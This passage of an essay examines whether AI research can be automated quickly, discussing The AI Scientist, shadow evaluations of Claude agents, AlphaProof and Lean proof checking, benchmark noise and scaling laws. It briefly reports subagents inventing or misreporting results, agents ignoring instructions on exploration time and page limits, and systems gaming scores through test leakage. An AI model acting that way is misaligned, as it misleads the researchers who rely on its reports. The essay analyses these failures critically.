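Most machine learning experiments run on computers but aren't simulations of this kind. No fusion takes place in a computer simulating a fusion capsule, so the programmers have to write in every effect that matters. If they leave out the membrane, it can't affect the result. A small language model actually learns from text. Nobody has to write down the laws that govern its learning, and a fault in the training data will affect the result even if the researcher doesn't know about it. A small training run is therefore a smaller instance of what researchers want to understand, and it can't go wrong the way the ignition forecast did.

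A small language model can still mislead because of its size, as can a scale model in a wind tunnel. The scale model is a solid wing in real air, but air flows differently around small objects. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Boeing Uses Jaguar to Validate Aircraft Modeling Applications* (2011), engineers have to extrapolate from the model to the full-sized aircraft by mostly empirical methods, which can lead to unpleasant surprises in flight tests. CFD avoids this problem because it can simulate the aircraft at full size, though it only approximates how the air behaves. A researcher with a small language model also has to extrapolate, and only evidence from larger models can show how well the small results carry over.

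Some experiments in AI research are harder to classify. It helps to ask whether the process being studied actually takes place in the experiment. Training a robot to walk in a simulated world is a simulation if the researcher wants to know whether a real robot will stay upright, since that world has friction and worn motors only if a programmer added them. If the researcher is instead comparing how many attempts two learning methods need in the simulated world, the experiment is an instance of the process being studied, because both methods really do learn there.

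A test with a simulated user combines a real system with a simulated one. For example, a company might test a customer-service chatbot by having another language model play the customer. The chatbot is the real product, so a wrong price it gives is a real error. The simulated customer, however, may be more patient or write more clearly than real customers do. The test can therefore reveal faults in the chatbot but can't show how often real customers will run into them.

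The hardest case is a small model that researchers train only to imitate a flaw in a larger one. They might train it on examples of deceptive answers to test a method of detecting deception. The small model is a real neural network, so the test can show that the method works on at least one network. But the large model may have become deceptive for a different reason, such as a reward for answers that please people, and its deception may then look different internally. The small model is a simulation when researchers use it to judge whether the method would work on the large one. It has the features of the flaw that the researchers knew to copy, but may lack the ones that matter most for detection.

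## Digital experiments and the first automated AI scientists

The first premise of the case for fast automation is that experiments in AI research are digital. A training run happens on a computer, unlike a cell culture, in which living cells grow in a dish of nutrient fluid.

| | Training run | Cell culture |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A model is a file. With 7 billion parameters it takes up about 14 gigabytes, and every copy is identical | A biologist can split a culture in two, but the halves drift apart as the cells divide and mutate |
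| Running in parallel | The same code runs on one machine or a hundred, if there are enough chips | Every extra dish needs its own nutrients, space and handling |
| Stopping and resuming | The program saves its state at intervals and can continue from any saved point | Cells can survive freezing, but some die and the rest need time to recover |
| Replaying | A researcher can return to a saved point and change one setting | Cells can't go back to an earlier state |
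| Recording | Software can read any number in the model without disturbing it | Reading out all of a cell's active genes usually kills it |
| Materials and hands | Nothing beyond chips and electricity | Cells, fluids, incubators, and a person or robot to handle them |

Good records help most when something goes wrong. A researcher training a neural network can record its weights (the network's parameters), its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly). If the error jumps at step 40,000, the researcher can reload the state saved just before the jump, leave out a suspicious batch of text and see whether the error still jumps. By contrast, a biologist whose cell culture dies on its fortieth day has to start again with fresh cells and wait another forty days.

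### Where digital experiments fall short

Replaying a run exactly is harder than the table suggests. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. In a run on many chips, the order can depend on which chip finishes first. These differences are tiny at first, but each training step builds on the one before, so two runs with the same code and data can end with noticeably different weights. Engineers can force the chips to add in a fixed order, but this usually slows the run. Exact repetition hardly matters when researchers compare two training methods, because they average over several runs, but it matters more when they are tracing a rare fault, which may not recur in the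 second run.

Recording everything from the start of a training run isn't practical. Saving a 14-gigabyte model after each of 100,000 steps would take 1.4 million gigabytes of storage, so researchers save occasional checkpoints (copies of the training state) and recompute the rest if they need it.

A researcher may have a complete record of an experiment, including every weight in the model, and still be unable to say why the model gave a wrong answer, because the answer depends on billions of weights at once.

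Large training runs also take weeks or months. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so extra chips can shorten each step but can't run the steps in parallel.

### A research paper for 15 dollars

If every stage of an experiment happens on a computer, an AI system that can write code could in principle do the whole experiment alone, from the first idea to the final results. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-stage system that does this for small machine learning projects and writes a paper about each one. The researchers work at Sakana AI in Tokyo, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia, among other institutions.

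1. Ideas. People supply a short working program, such as one that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare in a few minutes. A large language model proposes changes to it and scores each one for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searches a database of papers and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. Experiments. A coding assistant called Aider plans a series of up to five experiments, edits the program and runs it. If the code crashes or takes too long, Aider receives the error message and tries again, up to four times. After each experiment it takes notes and revises the plan.
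3. Write-up. Aider fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and graphs, then searches for related papers to cite.
4. Review. Another language model scores the paper according to the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Each review costs 25 to 50 cents.

Lu and colleagues tried the system with four language models in three areas of machine learning. A batch of about fifty ideas took around 12 hours on eight high-end chips. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the best papers, the system turned 83 of 154 ideas into finished papers. Most of the other ideas failed at the experiment stage.

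The reported cost was about 10 to 15 dollars per paper, which seems to leave out the chips. With DeepSeek Coder, the cheapest of the four models, a whole batch cost about 10 dollars, far too little to rent eight such chips for 12 hours. The true cost was probably still low, because the experiments were small enough to run on cheaper chips.

The papers were weak. On the automatic reviewer's scale, Claude's papers averaged between 3.4 and 4.1 in the three areas, while papers that NeurIPS accepts average about 6. Lu and colleagues compare the system to a beginning researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it worked. One paper described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3 per cent improvement and named the wrong type of chip. Some ideas appeared to improve a language model only because the new code let the model see text it was supposed to predict.

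The digital records helped the team catch such mistakes. They compared one paper's main results with the experiment logs and found that the numbers matched exactly. The A-Lab's critics had to work out from X-ray patterns what the robots had made, whereas here the logs recorded what the program had done. It was still unclear from the logs why its method had worked. The paper credited its gain to a network with separate branches for the broad shape and the fine detail of the data. Lu and colleagues suspect that the two branches just specialised in different parts of the task, and say that more experiments are needed to find out.

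### The paper that passed review

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a starting program and replaced the fixed sequence of experiments with a branching search. Each node in the search is one experiment, with its code, results and errors. In each round, the system works on several nodes in parallel, trying to repair those that crashed and improve those that ran. A language model then chooses the best node as the starting point for the next stage. The stages are a simple prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove one component at a time to see whether it mattered. The system also repeats the best experiments with different random starting values to measure how much the results vary by chance.

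Because its experiments run on a computer, the system can abandon one line of experiments and return to an earlier one by loading a file. It also downloads most of its data with one line of code. A biologist exploring fifty branches this way would need to keep fifty cultures alive.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, gives the fullest account of how the second system did in peer review. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR 2025, another leading conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the higher-scoring paper.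 The team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand for any AI-written paper, so the workshop never formally accepted it even though it had passed review.

The successful paper tested a training penalty meant to help a network combine familiar pieces in new ways. The penalty made little difference and sometimes did harm. Yamada and colleagues later found inaccurate figure captions in the paper and a possible overlap between its training and test data.

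One acceptance from three submissions is a generous measure of the system's ability. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. People also filtered the system's output at every stage and chose which three papers to submit, although they didn't edit the papers. Lu and colleagues judged that one of the three met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

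They also report that papers improve with newer language models and with more experiments per paper. They measured both trends with their automatic reviewer. On papers from 2025, its verdicts matched the conference's decisions about as well as a human reviewer's would (66 per cent, on a measure where guessing gives 50). But it would have accepted 52 per cent of the papers that the conference rejected, compared with 17 per cent for human reviewers. A lenient reviewer can still rank papers in the right order, so the trends may be real, but its scores can't show when the papers will be good enough.

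### Why machine learning came first

Automated AI scientists may have begun with machine learning because the field is easy for AI to automate, perhaps because most of its ideas are small variations on known ones. Or they may have begun there because the whole research loop could run on a computer, however hard the thinking is. If the field itself is easy, AI research should be automated earlier and more fully than other sciences. If the reason was that the research could run on a computer, AI systems should do about as well in any field with purely computational experiments, and AI research has an advantage only over fields that need a laboratory.

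The system's developers, Lu and colleagues, chose machine learning because its experiments "typically occur entirely on the computer". They claim in their 2024 paper that the method could work in almost any discipline that has a way to run experiments automatically, such as laboratory robots. UBC's 2026 announcement, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, likewise describes the system's restriction to computer science as temporary.

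It also helped that machine learning researchers share data and code in standard formats, and that conferences such as ICLR publish their reviews, which the team used to test the automatic reviewer. The developers also knew the field well enough to judge the papers themselves. These advantages are weak evidence of how hard the field's research questions are.

The results also fit the second explanation better. The system finished more than half of its projects at very low cost, but few were worth publishing. A direct test would have the same system write papers in machine learning and in another computational field, such as simulated ecology, and have experts in each field grade them.

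Even in machine learning, only some research can be done through short computer experiments. Both versions of The AI Scientist stopped any experiment that ran for more than an hour or two. Such a system can't test a method that makes a difference only in a month-long training run, however good its ideas are.

### Two unpublished questions and six days

The AI Scientist largely chose its own projects, so it could stick to ideas that were quick to test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents less choice. In what they call a "shadow evaluation", they gave an agent the main research question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then asked each submission's authors to review the result as if it were a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same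 question.

For one question, the agent had to find out whether researchers can measure and control a language model's persona (stable patterns of behaviour such as caution or cheerfulness) by changing the model's weights. For the other, it had to design an alarm for TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. TabPFN becomes less accurate, without warning, when new data differ from its reference data. The alarm had to respond to real drops in accuracy and ignore harmless changes.

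Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, Kirgis and colleagues provided $3,000 in model credit, separate credit for renting chips, and full access to a computer and the web. They set a deadline of five days and later extended it to six. Each agent could delegate tasks to other copies of the model, called subagents, and send its drafts to several AI reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers with code to reproduce every result. One agent traced repeated crashes on four rented machines to a missing folder. When a new test seemed to overturn its main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected an agent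 to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix. The team did have to repair a bug in the software that ran the agents, and asked for a more readable rewrite at the end.

### Why the original authors rejected the papers

On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. The reviewers liked the agents' first ideas, which resembled their own early approaches. They objected mainly to what the agents did next.

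Both agents gave up on good ideas after weak tests. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration, but settled on a method after five and dropped the alternatives. Its five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) appeared to be hand-picked. The agent measured a trait mainly by counting words from a list, after training the model on text full of that kind of word. David Africa, one of the original authors, pointed out that this could make the control look better than it was.

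The TabPFN project shows that a full record of a model's internal activity may explain little. The agent could read all the model's activations and gradients. It tried several internal signals, and none of them beat methods that look only at the model's outputs, so it argued that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Nguyen added that these particular signals hadn't worked in earlier research either, so people with the same access had also struggled.

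The agent proposed an alarm based on the model's outputs instead. It scored 0.76 on data the agent had altered artificially but only 0.60 on data with real changes (a score of 0.5 is no better than chance). Like a simulation, an artificial change can leave out something that matters in reality. Nguyen also thought the alarm largely repeated published methods.

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its criticisms overlapped with those of the human experts. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but neither tried a fundamentally different approach. They also left more than half of their model credit unspent, ignored instructions about how long to explore, and exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection.

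Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. The results therefore don't show that AI can already judge research better than it can produce it. If it could, developers could use AI reviewers to train better AI researchers. Research papers have no counterpart to the program that checks a formal proof.

### How far two cases go

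Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers are also co-authors of the study, knew that AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge all this, and that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They invited collaborators with other views and released the reviews, though the logs and the agent's paper are public for only one of the two projects. Bias alone probably doesn't explain such low scores, because many of the objections are specific enough for another expert to check.

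The task may also have been unfair to the agents. They had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. The original authors had much more time and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or computing power would have changed the outcome, since the agents left resources unused and the reviewers mostly criticised the agents' choices.

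To check whether the problem lay with Claude or its software, the team repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding tool. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for larger tests or writing. It did find a dataset with real changes, but it too produced no new contribution, so the failures are not limited to one company's model.

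They may still be temporary. In trial runs with Claude's step-by-step reasoning switched off, the papers were too poor to send to the reviewers. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with more papers and newer models.

### Clark's argument that AI research is mostly engineering

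The failures would matter less if AI progress seldom depended on research of this kind. Jack Clark argues in his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research* that it seldom does. In his account, the field mostly advances when people enlarge a working system, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. New ideas on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are rare. He thinks AI systems can already do most of the engineering, so they could keep AI advancing even without much creativity, though more slowly than with it.

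Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supports this with results from several tests. On CORE-Bench, where AI systems have to reproduce the results of published papers from their code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. Anthropic also asked its models to speed up the training of a small language model. They made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. A person is expected to need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. AI systems did less well on PostTrainBench, where they give small models further training. The best scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions that human experts had trained.

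A program can score the result in all of these tests. Kirgis and colleagues place CORE-Bench and PostTrainBench in this category and designed their own study to cover what such tests leave out. Their findings and Clark's evidence therefore agree about engineering. Clark also accepts that it isn't clear how much AI research, as distinct from engineering, AI systems can automate. He estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. He puts the chance at only 30 per cent by 2027 because he thinks the work requires some creativity.

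The disagreement is about how much progress can come from work that can be clearly scored. In Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the team behind the shadow evaluations expect AI to make quick gains where success is easy to measure, such as running models more efficiently, but they don't expect this to lead to explosive progress. According to the study itself, though, nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research, so its results can't rule out Clark's view.

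However, rare insights may not be the right thing to look for. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed at more ordinary decisions, such as using realistic data, noticing a dead end and starting again, not for lack of an idea like the transformer. The cycle that Clark describes needs such decisions too. The agents dealt well with crashes, which come with error messages. But when a larger model trains without trouble and learns less than expected, someone has to decide whether the cause is the data, the method or chance.

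Clark quotes Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1 per cent inspiration and 99 per cent perspiration. If those were shares of working time, then under Amdahl's law AI could make research up to 100 times faster by taking over the perspiration. But a poor decision can waste all the work that follows it. The TabPFN agent rejected its six original approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time refining a paper that the reviewer considered fundamentally flawed. A researcher who read its log on the first evening might have sent it back to test those approaches on better data. The study deliberately left people out of such decisions, so it provides much less evidence about how far the same agents could speed up a researcher who makes those decisions.

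## Theorem proving as a comparison

The second premise of the case for fast automation is that researchers can check results easily. Mathematics supports this premise best, because a computer can decide whether a proof is correct, and AI systems have become much better at proving theorems. Some parts of AI research can be checked in a similar way, but much of it can't.

### How a computer checks a proof

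People can take years to check a long proof. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres, included hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees at a leading journal spent years on the proof and still couldn't certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to check it by computer.

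A program that does this is called a proof assistant. One is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. The user first writes the statement in Lean's formal language, in which every expression has exactly one meaning. To prove it, the user enters short commands called tactics, which turn the current goal into simpler ones. Suppose the statement is "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true". One tactic adds the assumption that P and Q are true, another splits the goal into proving Q and proving P, and both follow from the assumption.

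Lean builds a complete record of the argument from the tactics. A small part of the program, the kernel, accepts this record only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Users have to trust the kernel, but not the person or AI system that wrote the proof. To leave a step for later, a user writes "sorry" in its place, which makes gaps easy to find.

An AI system can practise against the same check, attempting millions of proofs and getting a correct verdict on each without a person reading any of them.

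### AlphaProof's training loop

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned this way. It is built around a 3-billion-parameter network that takes in the current goal, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. The team first trained the network on a large body of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs.

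The next stage needed far more problems than people had translated into Lean. The team trained a language model to translate problems from ordinary language, and it turned about a million of them into around 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then repeated the following loop.

1. The system picks a statement, sets a compute budget and decides at random whether to try to prove or disprove it.
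2. A search program tries the tactics that the network suggests and spends most of its effort on the promising lines.
3. Lean carries out each tactic, and the kernel checks any finished proof. The attempt ends in a proof, a disproof or a timeout.
4. The network trains on the successful attempts. Every tactic costs a point, so it learns to prefer short proofs.

Many of the automatic translations may have changed a problem's meaning, but this did little harm in training because the network could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement.

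The loop used about 80,000 chip-days, or 4,000 of Google's chips running for 20 days. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those before returning to the original. It used this method at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. It solved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking two to three days for each. A second system handled geometry, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

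AlphaProof's search took a lot of computing even though its proofs could be checked exactly. On a set of problems from an undergraduate competition, it solved 27.9 per cent with two chip-minutes per problem and 56.1 per cent with 500 chip-days per problem, so doubling its success rate took 360,000 times as much computing. Exact checking also didn't help equally in every subject. On past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 75.7 per cent in number theory but only 20.3 per cent in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. Lean checks proofs in both subjects equally well, so something else must explain the gap.

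### Checked and unchecked results in 2026

AlphaProof worked on competition problems, which already have solutions. In 2026, AI companies moved on to open research problems. Axiom, a start-up whose system writes its proofs in Lean, has solved some of them in about 24 hours, its founding mathematician told Axios (*AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). In August, Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least ten years. OpenAI published Lean proofs of all ten, none of which contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

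In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem that asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to OpenAI, as reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, its model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

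The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each selected result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Lean would reject a proof that depended on such an error, but the error could still appear in the accompanying text.

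Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is mainly worried about the majority of the proofs, which Lean hasn't checked. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem the model tends to fail on. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a specialist in Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

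Three more announcements followed on 26 October. OpenAI released its model's work on two of the problems but withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it, so the result is still only a claim.

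Even without the unchecked results, these are hard problems, and the progress since AlphaProof is large. It is less clear how much of that progress is due to exact checking. AlphaProof learned directly from Lean's checks of its proofs, but OpenAI described the model that in May solved a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946 as general-purpose. In the Navier–Stokes case, the solution was formalised only after the model had found it. Exact checks may still have played a large part in training these models, but the results alone don't show that.

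### What mathematics has no checker for

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement means what the mathematician intended. If someone accidentally writes contradictory assumptions, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because the assumptions never hold. A bad translation into Lean that was harmless in AlphaProof's training could leave a mathematician with a proof of the wrong theorem.

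The written argument can also differ from the one that Lean checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they told ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it produced a proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted, so the faulty argument was never checked.

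Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the written proof controls a function's derivatives using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean version needs five. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. But a mathematician who wants to learn the method from the written proof still has to check that proof.

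Lean can't check whether a result is new, either. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found existing solutions in the literature, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. A website had listed the problems as open only because its owner didn't know of a solution.

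Choosing questions and inventing good definitions are even harder to check. Hubert and colleagues note that AlphaProof works with a fixed library of concepts, whereas research mathematics keeps adding new ones, and they leave open how an AI system could learn what is interesting. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model itself posed some of the questions in the October release, because those questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. If so, AI systems can already come up with questions, but mathematicians still have to decide which answers matter.

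Mathematicians also have to understand the answers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. When a proof takes hours to check but months to understand, correct theorems can accumulate much faster than mathematicians learn from them.

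### AI research by cost of checking

AI research most resembles theorem proving where a program can score every attempt. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, works on such problems. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it improves code. A person supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. A language model proposes changes, the system compiles and scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

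*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists several uses of AlphaEvolve that are directly relevant to AI. They include scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up the code for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computing in a large neural network. Engineers can easily check such code by running the old and new versions on the same inputs, comparing the outputs and timing both. This doesn't prove the versions equivalent, since they could differ on an untested input, but an engineer can test thousands of inputs in minutes.

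Writing a good evaluator can take much longer than running it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts worked for many months to find the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions. The time spent on checking should include those months, although the evaluator can then score any number of attempts.

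Other kinds of AI research are more expensive to check.

| Kind of research | What counts as success | How to check it | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chip code | The same output in less time | Run both versions on the same inputs | Minutes |
| Cheaper inference (running a trained model) | Lower cost for equally good answers | Measure the cost, then compare benchmark scores | Minutes for the cost, longer for the quality |
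| New architecture (network design) or training method | A better model from the same compute | Train models both ways and compare them | Hours for small models, weeks or months for the largest |
| Better research judgement | Better choices of what to work on | Follow the chosen projects, without knowing how the rejected ones would have gone | Months or years, with no agreed test |
| Alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) | Good behaviour even in situations that nobody tested | Test many situations and look for warning signs inside the model | No agreed test |

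In alignment research, a model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only during tests could get the same score, even on an expensive test.

### How many questions it takes to see a small gain

A new training method rarely makes a model better at everything, and many improvements are small. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of 500 benchmark questions correctly. The standard error, which measures how far the score typically strays from the model's true accuracy by chance, is

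√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

The difference between two models' scores includes the noise in both. With *n* questions for each model, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / *n*). Researchers often want a gain to be at least two standard errors before they believe it. For a one-point gain, that means a standard error of half a point, which takes 16,800 questions per model. Even then, a real one-point gain would miss the threshold half the time, because the measured gain is as likely to be below one point as above it. Detecting such a gain 80 per cent of the time would take about 34,000 questions per model.

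Giving both models the same questions helps, since a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If one model is right and the other wrong on only 10 per cent of the questions, about 4,000 questions reduce the standard error to half a point.

Adding questions to a benchmark can't remove the variation between training runs. Suppose the true accuracy of models trained by the same method from different random starting values has a standard deviation of one point. To compare two methods with a standard error of half a point, a researcher would have to train eight models with each method, even with unlimited benchmark questions. Researchers can afford 16 runs of a tiny model, but no company would train 16 frontier models to test one idea.

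Researchers can reduce the noise by measuring how well a model predicts text, since millions of words then contribute to the score. But slightly better predictions don't always make a model better at the tasks people want it for.

Noise matters more when AI systems generate the ideas, because they can test so many. Suppose a system tries 1,000 changes, of which ten give a real one-point gain and the rest do nothing, and it keeps every change that measures at least two standard errors better. About five of the good changes will pass, and so will about 23 useless ones, by chance. Fewer than one in five of the changes it keeps would be real improvements. Repeating the test with new questions and new training runs would remove nearly all the useless changes, but it would take more compute and lose some of the good ones. Lean, by contrast, would reject every attempt to prove a false statement,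 even if a system made a billion of them.

### Better scores without better models

A system that searches for high scores may find ways to raise the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. The AI Scientist, for example, appeared to improve some language models by letting them see the text they were supposed to predict. A program meant to speed up chip code could raise its score by storing the answers to the test inputs. Unlike noise, these errors remain when a researcher repeats the test, because the score is higher every time.

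Engineers can close loopholes once they know about them. When AlphaProof works on one part of a proof, its software temporarily treats the other parts as proved, and a system rewarded for finished proofs might learn to misuse this shortcut. AlphaProof's team restricted access to it, but the real protection is that the kernel checks the whole proof at the end. In the chip-code example, engineers can test the program on inputs it has never been run on. No similar check can establish that a model has become more helpful, or that its good behaviour will last.

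Software work with a clear specification and a fast test, such as speeding up chip code, therefore belongs in the same reference class as theorem proving. Naam, who doubts that AI progress will run away, also expects AI to far surpass people in "highly verifiable" fields, including formal mathematics and parts of computer science. Making inference cheaper belongs in that class only partly, because engineers can measure the savings quickly but need a noisier test to tell whether the answers have become worse.

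Progress in mathematics is weak evidence about research judgement or alignment, because neither has a checker like the one for proofs. Even mathematics has no checker for choosing which questions to work on, the part of it most like research judgement.

Testing a new architecture or training method is closer to laboratory science than to theorem proving. The experiment runs on a computer and produces a number, but researchers have to repeat it, training a model each time, to separate a real gain from luck. The cost depends largely on how small a model they can use and still trust the result.

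## Results that hold in small models and fail in large ones

The third premise of the case for fast automation is that results from small models carry over to large ones. A small training run is a real instance of learning rather than a simulation of it, but the model a company wants to improve may take thousands of times more compute. AI agents can already run hundreds of small experiments in a couple of days. The value of those experiments depends on how many of their results hold in large models.

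### Scaling laws

Companies experiment on small models because language models improve with size in a fairly regular way. Researchers track this with the loss, a number that gets lower as a model gets better at predicting text. According to *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025), the loss often falls as a power of the amount of training data or the number of parameters. A similar rule holds for training compute. Researchers call these rules scaling laws, and the one for compute has the form

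loss = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is the compute, and *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The rest is the reducible loss, and the exponent *b* sets how quickly it falls as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a *b* of 0.093 for small modern transformers, and other researchers have measured values up to about 0.15. If *b* is 0.10, ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by about 21 per cent, and halving that loss takes about 1,000 times the compute.

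Reducible loss plotted against compute on logarithmic axes is a straight line. A laboratory can train a few small models, draw a line through their results and extend it to predict the loss of a much larger model. To compare two training methods, it draws a line for each. If the lines are parallel, the method that wins on small models wins by the same factor at every size. If one line is steeper, the lines cross somewhere, and the better method changes at that point.

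Suppose method A has a reducible loss of *C*^(−0.10) and method B has a reducible loss of 0.9 × *C*^(−0.09), where *C* is compute as a multiple of a small reference budget.

| Compute | Reducible loss, A | Reducible loss, B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 10% lower |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.732 | 7.9% lower |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.595 | 5.8% lower |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.393 | 1.3% lower |
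| 38,000 | 0.348 | 0.348 | about equal |
| 1,000,000 | 0.251 | 0.260 | 3.3% higher |

The lines cross where *C*^(0.01) = 1/0.9, so *C* = (1/0.9)^100, or about 38,000. At the reference budget, A would need 2.9 times the compute to match B, so a laboratory that tested only there would choose B over A. At a million times that budget, B would need about 1.4 times the compute to match A. A factor of a million is realistic because Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves from about 10^16 operations upwards, and the general trend they use for notable models reaches about 10^22 by 2023. The most capable models of that year used more.

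Testing at several sizes would show that B's lead is shrinking, but the crossing point is hard to predict. If the laboratory measures the lead correctly at *C* = 1 but is off by one percentage point at *C* = 100, its forecast of the crossing could be as low as 5,000 or as high as 900,000. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2 per cent change in a language model's loss can mean a 40 per cent change in the estimated compute.

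### Changes to the transformer

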